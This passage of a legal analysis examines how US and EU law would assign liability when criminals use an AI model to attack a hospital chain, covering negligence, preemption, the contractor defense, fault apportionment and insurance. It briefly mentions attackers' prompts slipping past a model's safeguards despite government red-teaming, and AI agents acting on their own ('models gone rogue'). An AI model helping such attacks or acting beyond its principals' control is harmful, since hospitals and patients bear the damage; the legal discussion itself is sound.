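
The government would usually be immune, so a hospital that wanted compensation for the attack would probably sue the developer. Its two main options would be claims for negligence and product liability. For negligence, it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage through that failure. For product liability, it would argue that the model had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. Many states apply strict liability to some product claims, which means a seller can owe damages for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution.

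### Lawsuits against AI companies so far

Courts have let several claims of both kinds past the first stage, but they have not settled when an AI developer is liable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against Character.AI and Google go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. According to the slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the ruling allows courts to treat a chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The case settled before any court considered whether the app was defective.

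Whether a chatbot is a product or a service matters because strict liability generally applies to products, not services. If courts classify it as a service, people who sue over it will have to prove that the company was careless. Even if it is a product, according to The National Law Review, developers may argue that the usual test for a defective design does not fit because nobody can trace a particular answer to specific programming.

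Many more cases are pending. OpenAI faced over 50 consumer harm suits by early September 2026, including 30 new ones about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) described five private complaints filed around the same time in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California courts were still handling a group of cases together on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

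In June, a German court went further on a different kind of claim, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the argument that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling would not help the hospital much, because the attacker got the answers he wanted.

### When a criminal misused the model

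The attacker's crime does not automatically excuse the developer. Under a common rule in American injury law, a company can be liable for someone else's crime if the risk of that crime made the company's own conduct careless. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to a Washington landlord after an intruder assaulted a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew about earlier attacks in the building and had let its security decline.

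Manufacturers of ordinary goods have often had more success defending themselves. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the buildings' owner sued companies that made fertilizer products of the kind the bombers had used. The Third Circuit rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that terrorists would turn these products into a bomb.

An AI developer would have trouble arguing that a cyberattack was unforeseeable, because it tests its models for that use, publishes reports on the danger and builds safeguards against it. It could still argue that it could not have known what this particular attacker would do. OpenAI makes that argument in a widow's suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and the company replies that it could not have known his plans and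 had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No court appears to have decided yet whether a developer must pay damages for a crime that its model helped someone commit.

The hospital would need logs or other evidence that the attacker used this model, and it would have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. It would also have to answer the argument that he could easily have done the same damage with a free model from another company, in which case the developer's carelessness may not have caused it. A finding like Anthropic's, that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code in the Fable 5 dispute, would help a developer make that argument in an injury case.

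### Compliance with a standard

Even if the hospital can prove all of this, the developer might answer that government experts tested the model and did not object to its release. This is a compliance defense, the argument that a company took enough care because it met the government's standard.

American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care, but seldom as a complete defense. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving too fast. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980), a four-year-old girl suffered severe burns when her cotton pajamas caught fire at a stove. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award against the fabric's manufacturer that included $1 million in punitive damages. The test was weak, and the manufacturer knew how easily the fabric burned.

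Some states give more weight to compliance. In Texas, a jury must presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. The injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. A similar presumption applies if a federal agency approved the product before sale. An informal review would probably not trigger either presumption, because it involves no mandatory standard and officials deny that they approve anything.

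BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 does not envision a safe harbor, meaning a process that protects companies that complete it, but that courts often refer to voluntary standards when they consider what conduct was reasonable. A developer could therefore tell a jury that it submitted to the best testing available and fixed what the testers found. This would be good evidence if the testers had looked for the kind of attack that occurred, but rather poor evidence if they had focused on another risk, such as biological weapons.

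The developer might also struggle to get evidence of the review. A court would probably want the reviewers' own testimony or findings rather than a company's paraphrase, such as Anthropic's report of what CAISI researchers thought of its safeguards. Federal agencies can often refuse to let employees testify in private lawsuits, under rules that the Supreme Court upheld in 1951. Officials who wanted to avoid being associated with a bad release would have reason to refuse.

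### Preemption and binding approval

Preemption is a stronger defense because it can end an injury claim no matter how careless the company was. It depends on a conflict between state law and federal law. State injury law counts because a jury that awards damages for a missing warning in effect requires the company to give one.

Two cases about Medtronic's medical devices show how much the type of federal review matters. Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let Medtronic sell the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. Such a review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval, and the FDA had told Medtronic not to treat the result as an endorsement of the device's safety. The Supreme Court let Lohr's claims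 go forward. The FDA had compared the pacemaker with older ones but had not required a particular design.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had gone through full federal approval, and Medtronic then had to make it almost exactly as the approved application described. The governing statute also barred states from adding their own safety requirements. The Court held that federal law preempted the claim because a jury verdict that the design was defective would in effect have required a different catheter from the one federal law required.

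The difference in hours did not decide the cases. According to Anthropic, government testers and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, well above the average spent reviewing a fully approved device. But the review did not require Anthropic to keep the safeguards as they were. Anthropic could have strengthened them without asking anyone, so an injury claim over weak safeguards would not have conflicted with any federal duty.

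The manufacturer in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) also lost because it had been free to make its product safer. Diana Levine lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but its rules let the manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. The Supreme Court held that the approval did not bar Levine's claim without clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning.

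In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about thigh fractures in people taking an osteoporosis drug, the Court said such evidence must show that the manufacturer fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the agency told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. The agency must also have acted with the force of law, for example by formally rejecting a proposed label. An official's comment on the phone that a warning seemed unnecessary would not be enough. An AI developer that wanted to rely on a spoken clearance would face the same objection.

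The Court ruled for a manufacturer again, by seven votes to two, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because its label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer. Monsanto had to use the label the agency had approved, and a federal statute barred states from requiring a different one. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) notes that the vote did not follow the usual ideological lines.

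Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that Monsanto was relying on the agency's specific decision about cancer warnings, not on the "mere fact" that the agency had registered its product. He distinguished an earlier case in which farmers had complained that a pesticide did not do what its label promised. The agency had not reviewed that promise, so its approval did not block their claims. So even if Congress made AI reviews binding, the testers' decision about biological weapons would probably not protect a developer from a claim about hospital software. The Federalist Society notes that Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote separately that it is still an open question how far agencies can displace state law at all.

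No federal statute appears to give an informal review of an AI model this kind of binding effect, and section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The export control directive on Fable 5 did claim the force of law, but when the Commerce Department lifted it on June 30, Anthropic was free to sell the model again and had no new duty to include particular safeguards. A developer in that position could comply with federal law and also take the extra precautions a state jury expected.

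### Could the government contractor defense apply?

Companies that build things for the government have another defense. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, which made it hard to push open against the water. The military had approved that design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

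1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court wanted to prevent juries from second-guessing officials' choices about military equipment, for which the government itself would be immune. Without the requirement to warn, a company that knew its design was dangerous could have kept quiet and let the government approve it.

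Suppose an official had told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 "only to these customers" and attached a list. The instruction would be precise about who could use the model but would not cover how the model should behave or how OpenAI should monitor its use. If a listed customer used it to attack a hospital, the hospital could blame OpenAI for supplying that customer or for failing to notice what the customer was doing. The list would be relevant only to the first complaint, and only if the official had chosen the names. If OpenAI had drawn up the list and an official had raised no objection, a court would be less likely to treat it as a government specification.

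A more basic problem is that the military did not buy the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI was selling its own product to private customers. The Court said in *Boyle* that the defense would not generally cover even a stock helicopter the government bought by model number. A developer would have a better argument if it had built a special version of a model for the Pentagon and the Pentagon had specified which safeguards to remove.

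The Court's latest decision on contractors involved a man the government had vetted. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee at Bagram Airfield, set off a suicide bomb that killed five people and wounded 17. The Army had interviewed and screened him, learned he had once been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, then hired him. Army investigators later found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. He had checked out tools he did not need for his job, built a bomb with them and walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour.

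Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal law did not bar his suit, because the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct he complained of. The Army had approved Nayeb as a worker, but it had not told Fluor to leave him unsupervised. Similarly, a developer may still have to monitor how a customer uses its model, even if officials have cleared that customer.

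Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. A jury would then have to judge military decisions, and lawyers might demand sensitive documents. A developer could raise a similar concern about classified AI tests, and some judges might be sympathetic. But the majority allowed a suit about an active war zone to proceed, so a suit about a commercial chatbot would be hard to exclude on this ground. *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the test after *Hencely* as specific to the conduct at issue, so a contractor needs evidence that officials required or authorized the very conduct that caused the harm.

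### Why an order can protect where a request cannot

If an order takes away a developer's choice, for example because federal law forbids it to supply a customer, a state court should not make it pay damages for obeying. Kavanaugh made a similar point in *Durnell*, writing that the law does not ordinarily penalize people for doing what the government had required. But a developer can still refuse a request, even if refusing is awkward, so a court can ask whether a careful company would have refused.

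After workers at Tyson Foods' Texas meatpacking plants caught COVID-19 in 2020, workers and relatives of those who had died sued the company in state court. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had kept the plants open at the direction of federal officials. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that Tyson had received, "at most, strong encouragement". The ruling was about which court should hear the cases, but a court would probably reach a similar conclusion if a developer called a White House request an instruction.

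Even an order protects a company only for what the order requires. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off access for Americans too. If an American customer sued over the lost access, Anthropic would have to argue that it had no other practical way to comply.

An unlawful order may not protect the person who follows it. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court recalled the case of a navy captain named Little, who seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy. The orders went beyond what Congress had allowed, and in 1804 the Court held Little personally liable to the ship's owner. Similarly, a government contractor's protection depends on whether the government validly gave it authority. A developer that followed a request with no basis in statute would be in a worse position than Little, because he was ordered to act.

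Congress solved this problem for some orders in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require companies to put its contracts first. Section 707 says that nobody is liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Courts have applied it mainly in contract disputes, so it is less certain how far it protects companies in injury cases. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, and removing them had led to an injury, section 707 would have been the company's best defense. Anthropic could not have used that defense if it had dropped the restrictions after a phone call, because it would have had no order to cite.

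An informal government request has at least once served as a defense as well as a formal order would have. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines. It blamed the delays on military work, which officials had asked suppliers to put first, mostly without issuing formal orders. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit threw out a verdict of about $24.5 million for Eastern and held that such requests could excuse the delay. Officials could have issued binding orders under the Defense Production Act if suppliers had refused, and the court saw little point in requiring them to issue those orders when suppliers cooperated.

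OpenAI could have cited that case if a customer with an early-access contract had sued over the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. It would still have had to show that officials had the power to order the delay, and that power is much less clear for AI models than it was for military aircraft. The case would not help against the hospital, whose complaint is about an injury, not a late delivery.

### Agent Orange and the cost of complying

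A company can have a defense and still pay a large settlement. In the 1960s the government used the Defense Production Act to make several chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed over Vietnam. It prescribed the formula and told the companies to mark the drums with an orange band and nothing to identify the product. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses they blamed on the herbicide. The companies settled for $180 million in 1984, four years before the Supreme Court recognized the contractor defense in *Boyle*.

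Two of them, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, asked the government to reimburse their legal costs and their shares of the settlement, roughly $19 million and $3 million. They argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover them when it forced them to make a dangerous product to its design. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two. It described section 707 as providing "immunity, not indemnity", meaning that it gives a company a defense in court but no right to reimbursement from the government. The Court also doubted that any official would have made such a promise, since federal law generally forbids agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided.

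This precedent is discouraging for AI developers. Companies that had no legal choice could not recover their losses from the government, and a developer that voluntarily agreed to a request would have an even weaker claim.

### A formal alternative in the SAFETY Act

Congress has limited liability for reviewed technologies before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some companies were reluctant to sell security products because a single failure could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection. If the department designates a product as an anti-terrorism technology, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed an amount of insurance that the department sets, and courts cannot award punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defense applies.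 The injured person can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

The protection covers technology deployed to defend against an attack, and only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism. A developer might seek it for a version of Mythos that hospitals use to find flaws in their own networks. If terrorists broke in anyway, the Act could limit what the developer owed for the failure. The Act would help the developer little if the attackers had used the model themselves, or if they were ordinary criminals seeking a ransom.

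The European Union's new product liability directive also exempts manufacturers from liability for defects that resulted from complying with legal requirements, but the exemption does not mention requests. The directive applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, and can make manufacturers liable for defects even when they were not at fault. It compensates only individuals, so an injured patient could use it but a hospital company could not.

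### When the review helps the hospital

The review may help the hospital's lawyers more than the developer's. To prove negligence, the hospital's lawyers must show that the developer knew or should have known about the danger, and a report from government testers could prove that it knew. If CAISI had told the developer in May that a certain kind of prompt got past its safeguards, and the attacker used that kind of prompt in July, the developer would have trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable. In many states, evidence that a company consciously ignored a known danger can also support punitive damages. In the pajama case, an executive of the fabric's manufacturer had written years earlier that selling the fabric was like sitting on a powder keg.

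Lawyers already use warnings in this way against AI companies. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she had given the company his name, described the false clinical reports he was writing about her and asked it to intervene. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable. A warning from government experts would probably carry more weight with a jury than one from a single user.

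Departing from a request could look just as bad. Suppose officials asked a developer to wait four weeks and it released the model after two. In many states, breaking a safety statute can establish negligence almost automatically. Ignoring a request doesn't have that effect, but a jury could still hear that experts had wanted more time and the developer had refused. The developer might have had a good reason, such as a water company's urgent need for the model to check its control systems, but it would have to explain that reason to jurors who already knew that harm had followed the release.

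Even cooperating with officials produces evidence that is awkward for the developer. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials. The hospital's lawyers would ask whether OpenAI had rejected any changes that officials proposed, and why a company competent to release the model by itself had needed the government to point out flaws in the model.

It would be a mistake for a developer to avoid government tests in order to learn less about its model's dangers. The developer is also liable for dangers it should have discovered, and a jury would probably dislike a company that had turned down free testing by experts. The review is a problem for the developer mainly when it reveals a danger and the developer can't show what it did next.

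### What a developer's lawyer would want in writing

A careful lawyer would try to turn a phone call from an official into a document before the developer agreed to anything. The ideal letter would contain the following:

- **The source and legal force of the request.** It would name the official and the office, and say whether the developer had to comply. If so, it would cite the statute, preferably one with a shield like section 707.
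- **The exact conduct.** "Release the model only to the 20 customers listed below until July 9" is much more useful than "proceed carefully". The letter would also say who had chosen the customers and who had to monitor them.
- **The scope of the testing.** It would list what officials had tested, what they had found and what they had left out, with any classified details in an annex.
- **The developer's own warnings.** The lawyer would attach every serious danger that the developer knew about and ask the official to acknowledge receiving the list. This would help with the third condition in *Boyle* and make it harder for officials to say later that nobody had told them.
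- **Use in court.** The agency would agree that the developer could show the letter to a judge, and that an official would confirm that it was genuine.
- **Payment.** The lawyer would ask the government to cover injury claims, and would probably not get it. A 1958 law allows some agencies to promise this in defense contracts for unusually hazardous work, but it requires a formal decision by an official with the power to make it.

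Officials who phoned to avoid leaving a record would be unlikely to sign such a letter. The developer's lawyer could instead email the official the same day, setting out what the official had asked for and inviting corrections. Even if nobody replied, the email would be evidence of what the developer had understood at the time. But it would not turn the request into an order, and the hospital's lawyers could read it too. If it mentioned a danger that the developer went on to ignore, they would probably show it to the jury first.

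## How a loss would be divided: a worked case

A jury that hears about the review may well blame several parties, and state law then determines how much each pays. In an invented case, a developer gives officials 30 days' access to a new model and, at their request, limits its first release to a short list of customers. An official then says by phone that the government has no remaining concerns, and the developer releases the model widely. Criminals use it to shut down a hospital chain, which loses $300 million.

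Everyone else involved made mistakes too. The developer did not act on its own staff's warning about the kind of prompt the criminals used. Government testers skipped a test they had planned to run. The hospitals had put off a security update.

The jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the criminals, 25 percent on the developer, 20 percent on the government and 5 percent on the hospitals. Juries set these numbers without a formula, by weighing how badly each party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. The criminals are abroad, and nobody can make them pay. This example also assumes that the hospitals have overcome the usual obstacles to suing a developer, including the limits many states place on negligence claims for purely financial losses.

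### Five ways to divide $300 million

Under joint liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault, and that party can then try to recover some of the money from the others. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim bears the loss of any share that can't be collected.

| Rule | Developer pays | Government pays | Hospitals bear |
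|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, government immune | $285 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Separate liability, government immune but counted | $75 million | $0 | $225 million |
| Separate liability, government immune and left out | $93.75 million | $0 | $206.25 million |
| Separate liability, immunity waived | $75 million | $60 million | $165 million |
| Developer shielded, government immune | $0 | $0 | $300 million |

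In the first row, the hospitals lose 5 percent of their award for their own carelessness, and the developer owes the other 95 percent. The developer can't recover anything from criminals it can't find or a government it can't sue. Joint liability can be very hard on a party with little fault. In one case described by the Florida Senate, Disney was 1 percent at fault for a visitor's injuries but had to pay 86 percent of the damages. Florida has since largely abolished joint liability.

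In the third row, the shares without the government add up to 80 percent, so the court rescales them to make 100. The developer's share rises from 25 percent to 25/80, or 31.25 percent, and the hospitals' own share rises from 5 percent to 6.25 percent.

Waiving immunity under separate liability helps the hospitals but doesn't save the developer anything. Under joint liability, the developer would gain much more from a waiver. If it and the government split the $285 million in proportion to fault, the developer would pay about $158 million and the government about $127 million.

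### Blaming a government that is not in court

A developer facing separate liability has a reason to blame the government. The law firm Frantz Ward, in *Is That Seat Taken* (2019), calls this the "empty-chair defense", because the defendant blames someone who isn't there. It works only if the law lets a jury assign fault to the absent party, and states disagree about whether a jury may do so when that party is immune.

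A California court allowed it in an asbestos case. Ulysses Collins worked for years as a welder in naval shipyards and died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued several companies, including Plant Insulation. During deliberations, the jury asked why the Navy was not on the list of parties that could share the blame, and the judge told jurors not to speculate. The jury put 20 percent of the fault on Plant Insulation.

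In *Collins v. Plant Insulation Co* (2010), the California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial on the division of fault, with the Navy included. The Navy was immune from suit under the discretionary function exception, which would probably protect AI reviewers too. The court reasoned that because the exception applies even when officials abuse their discretion, Congress had protected the government from lawsuits without declaring that it had done nothing wrong.

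The result is different if the conduct was not wrongful under the law. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), an asbestos company wanted to assign part of the blame for a smoker's illness to tobacco companies. The California Supreme Court refused because the legislature had decided that selling cigarettes to people who knew the risks breached no legal duty.

An AI developer in California would therefore have to prove that the testers owed the hospitals a duty of care and breached it. That may be difficult if the government refuses to let its employees testify. Even if the developer proved both, it would still face the $285 million bill, because California keeps joint liability for financial losses and applies separate liability only to harms such as pain and suffering. If a patient won $1 million for pain and suffering and the jury used the same percentages, the developer would owe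 $250,000 of it.

A Georgia court would probably reach the $75 million result. Georgia law lets juries assign fault to immune parties, according to *Apportionment of Damages*, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that juries could also assign fault to a criminal attacker.

The Revised Code of Washington's *Percentage of fault* also counts most immune parties when dividing fault, and generally makes liability separate if the victim was partly at fault. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1998 that a careless company could not assign a share of fault to someone who had deliberately attacked a customer. Excluding the criminals leaves 50 percentage points of fault, including the developer's 25. If the jury kept the same proportions, the developer would owe $150 million.

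In *Sullivan v. Scoular Grain Co. of Utah* (1993), the Utah Supreme Court decided that juries could assign fault to an employer that was immune from suit. Justice Stewart objected that this "loads that fault entirely onto a plaintiff". He preferred to leave the employer out and divide its share among everyone else, including a plaintiff who was partly at fault. The majority thought it unfair to make defendants pay for more than their own fault. Indiana's first comparative fault law, from the early 1980s, left immune parties out, and *Nonparty Tortfeasors* (1984) criticized it for reasons similar to the majority's.

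Under either approach, the immune government's share of the loss falls on someone who had no part in its mistake. Supporters of counting the government when dividing fault think a careless developer shouldn't pay for careless officials. Opponents answer that the hospitals were less careless than the developer, so the hospitals have even less reason to pay.

Utah later adopted a compromise, now in the Utah Code's *Separate special verdicts on total damages and proportion of fault* (2008). If immune parties have less than 40 percent of the fault in total, the judge reduces their share to zero and rescales the other parties' shares. If they have 40 percent or more, their share stands. The government's 20 percent would therefore drop to zero, and the developer would pay $93.75 million. The legislature had mainly employers and state bodies in mind, so a court would first have to decide whether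 the rule covers a federal agency.

The cutoff can make a large difference to what the developer owes. Suppose the jury gave the developer 25 percent and the government 39 percent. After rescaling, the developer would owe about $123 million. If the government's share were 40 percent, the developer would owe $75 million. The judge may not tell jurors how this rule works.

Wherever a jury can assign a share of the fault to the government, every percentage point that moves there from the developer costs the hospitals $3 million. Their lawyers would therefore end up defending the testers, even if the hospitals believe the testers failed them. The lawyers might cite the White House's July statement about GPT-5.6 to show that developers alone decide when to release their models.

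### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970, the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. She added that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share if their choices contribute to the harm.

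A developer knows the most about its model, and it can protect every hospital in the country by improving one safeguard. But that safeguard does nothing against criminals who switch to another company's model. A hospital's offline backups would help against any attacker, though each hospital has to pay for its own. When only the government knows about a danger, it may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, since a warning may take only a phone call.

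How a loss is divided affects how much a developer gains from being careful. Suppose an attack like the one in the invented case has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a $10 million safeguard would cut that to 5 percent. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $15 million, so it is worth buying. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a developer that didn't buy it would be negligent.

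If a careful developer owes nothing, the safeguard saves it 10 percent of what it would otherwise pay after an attack. That comes to $28.5 million under joint liability, about $9.4 million if the government is left out, and $7.5 million if it is counted. On these invented figures, buying the safeguard would save the developer money only under joint liability. With a full shield, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

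This calculation exaggerates the problem, because the same safeguard might prevent attacks on many other victims and a developer also worries about losing customers. Separate liability also gives hospitals more reason to protect themselves, since they would bear $225 million of the loss instead of $15 million. But it assigns half the fault to criminals who won't respond to a lawsuit, which leaves the victims to bear that half of the loss.

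The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, proposed a middle course in 2000. A party that carelessly fails to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm would pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The usual example is a landlord who ignores a broken lock. Under this rule, the developer would owe 75 percent of the loss, or $225 million, and the hospitals would still absorb the government's share. It is uncertain whether courts would treat an AI developer like that landlord.

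Liability also has to be predictable enough for companies to respond to it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the standards for safe AI are still developing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies to test more rigorously, as it has in computer security.

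### Would a shield make developers less careful?

Several proposals would protect developers from some of this liability. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* describes a California bill, SB 813, that would let private organizations certify AI models and broadly protect the owners of certified models from claims for injury and property damage. The newsletter objects that the bill would remove companies' main incentive to make a model safe before release and leave a heavy burden on the certifiers.

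A liability shield need not have that effect if developers must meet a demanding standard to get it. They would then have to spend money on safety before release instead of risking a lawsuit afterward, and they might be more willing to show reviewers their worst test results. But this depends on the reviewer being able to enforce the standard, and CAISI has no power to do so. If a spoken go-ahead from its parent department fully protected a developer, neither the developer nor the government would lose money over a danger that the government's testing missed.

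OpenAI supported a different liability shield in Illinois. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* reports that the proposed law would protect AI labs when people use their models to cause very serious harm, such as killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in property damage. The $300 million hospital loss would fall below the $1 billion threshold. A developer could therefore owe damages for a serious attack but not for a much worse one, although it has most reason to prevent the worst attacks.

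### Would liability make officials too cautious?

If Congress waived immunity, the government's $60 million share would be four times CAISI's reported $15 million operating budget. The center probably wouldn't have to pay this itself, because a separate Treasury fund usually pays court judgments against the United States. Its testers wouldn't pay either. Individual officials would therefore have little financial reason to be careful, though a public judgment that they had been careless could still damage their careers.

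They could avoid that risk by refusing to review models or asking for more time, as defenders of immunity fear. They would be most tempted to delay if the hospitals could sue over a careless clearance but nobody could sue over an excessive delay.

These risks don't justify immunity for every mistake. Fear of lawsuits might distort an official's difficult judgments, but concealing a known danger isn't one of them. Holding officials liable for such concealment would probably discourage fewer useful reviews than holding them liable for choosing the wrong tests.

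### The administration's support for lawsuits

The administration now supports liability for developers but not for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* describes an earlier White House framework that advised states not to hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". In the invented case, that policy would leave the hospitals with the whole $300 million loss.

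On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to ensure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He then told CNBC that the government would not give the labs a liability shield or take over their responsibility. "They can slow down any time they want to," he said (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers, not*).

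There is a good argument for this position. Developers build the models and profit from them, and they might test less if they expected the government to pay for their mistakes. But Bessent had taken part in the government's talks with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. If a government influences releases but insists that developers bear all the losses, it has little financial reason to use that influence carefully.

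Bessent's position also fits some state rules better than others. If developers alone should answer for their models, a jury should not be able to reduce a developer's share by blaming federal testers, but Georgia's approach allows it to do so.

On October 9 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough to support the policy. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an AI agent acts on its own. Intent should be easier to prove in the invented case, because human criminals chose the target.

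Two proposals in Congress would make it easier for the hospitals to sue and win. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under either proposal, the size of the hospitals' award would still depend on how the law divided the loss.

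By mid-November the administration had softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from an AI software company's news page, reported that the task force had urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents for 12 months. Officials worried that the threat of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information. As reported, the advice applies to regulators, so it would not stop the hospitals from suing.

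Injury law is mainly state law, so states can act without waiting for the White House. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

### What insurers would cover

The hospitals would probably turn first to their own cyber insurance, which often covers the cost of restoring systems and some lost income. If they have a $50 million policy that pays in full, and the developer pays $75 million under separate liability, the hospitals still have $175 million in losses. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue for that amount, so the hospitals' insurer might also pursue the developer.

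Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. If the criminals turned out to be working for a foreign government, the hospitals could lose both their coverage and any realistic chance of collecting from the attackers.

The developer's own insurance may not cover the loss. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability insurance. A developer can look for specialized coverage, but an insurer has good reason to limit how much it will pay, because criminals could use the same flaw in a model against hundreds of hospitals in one week, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time.

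The insurer would also have to prepare for lawsuits in many states. For the same attack and jury findings, it might face a claim for $75 million in Georgia or $285 million in California. A policy with a $100 million limit would cover the first claim, but the developer would have to pay the remaining $185 million of the second. A leading developer could probably afford that, but a smaller one might go bankrupt and leave the hospitals unpaid.

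Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for at least part of the harm. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. To do that, they need to know how a developer tests its models and what the results were. An insurer learns very little from a phone call in which an official raises no concerns, and the developer may not be free to share classified results. The independent audits endorsed in the White House Accord could be more useful if the auditors let insurers read their findings.

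## Who answered when reviews failed in other fields

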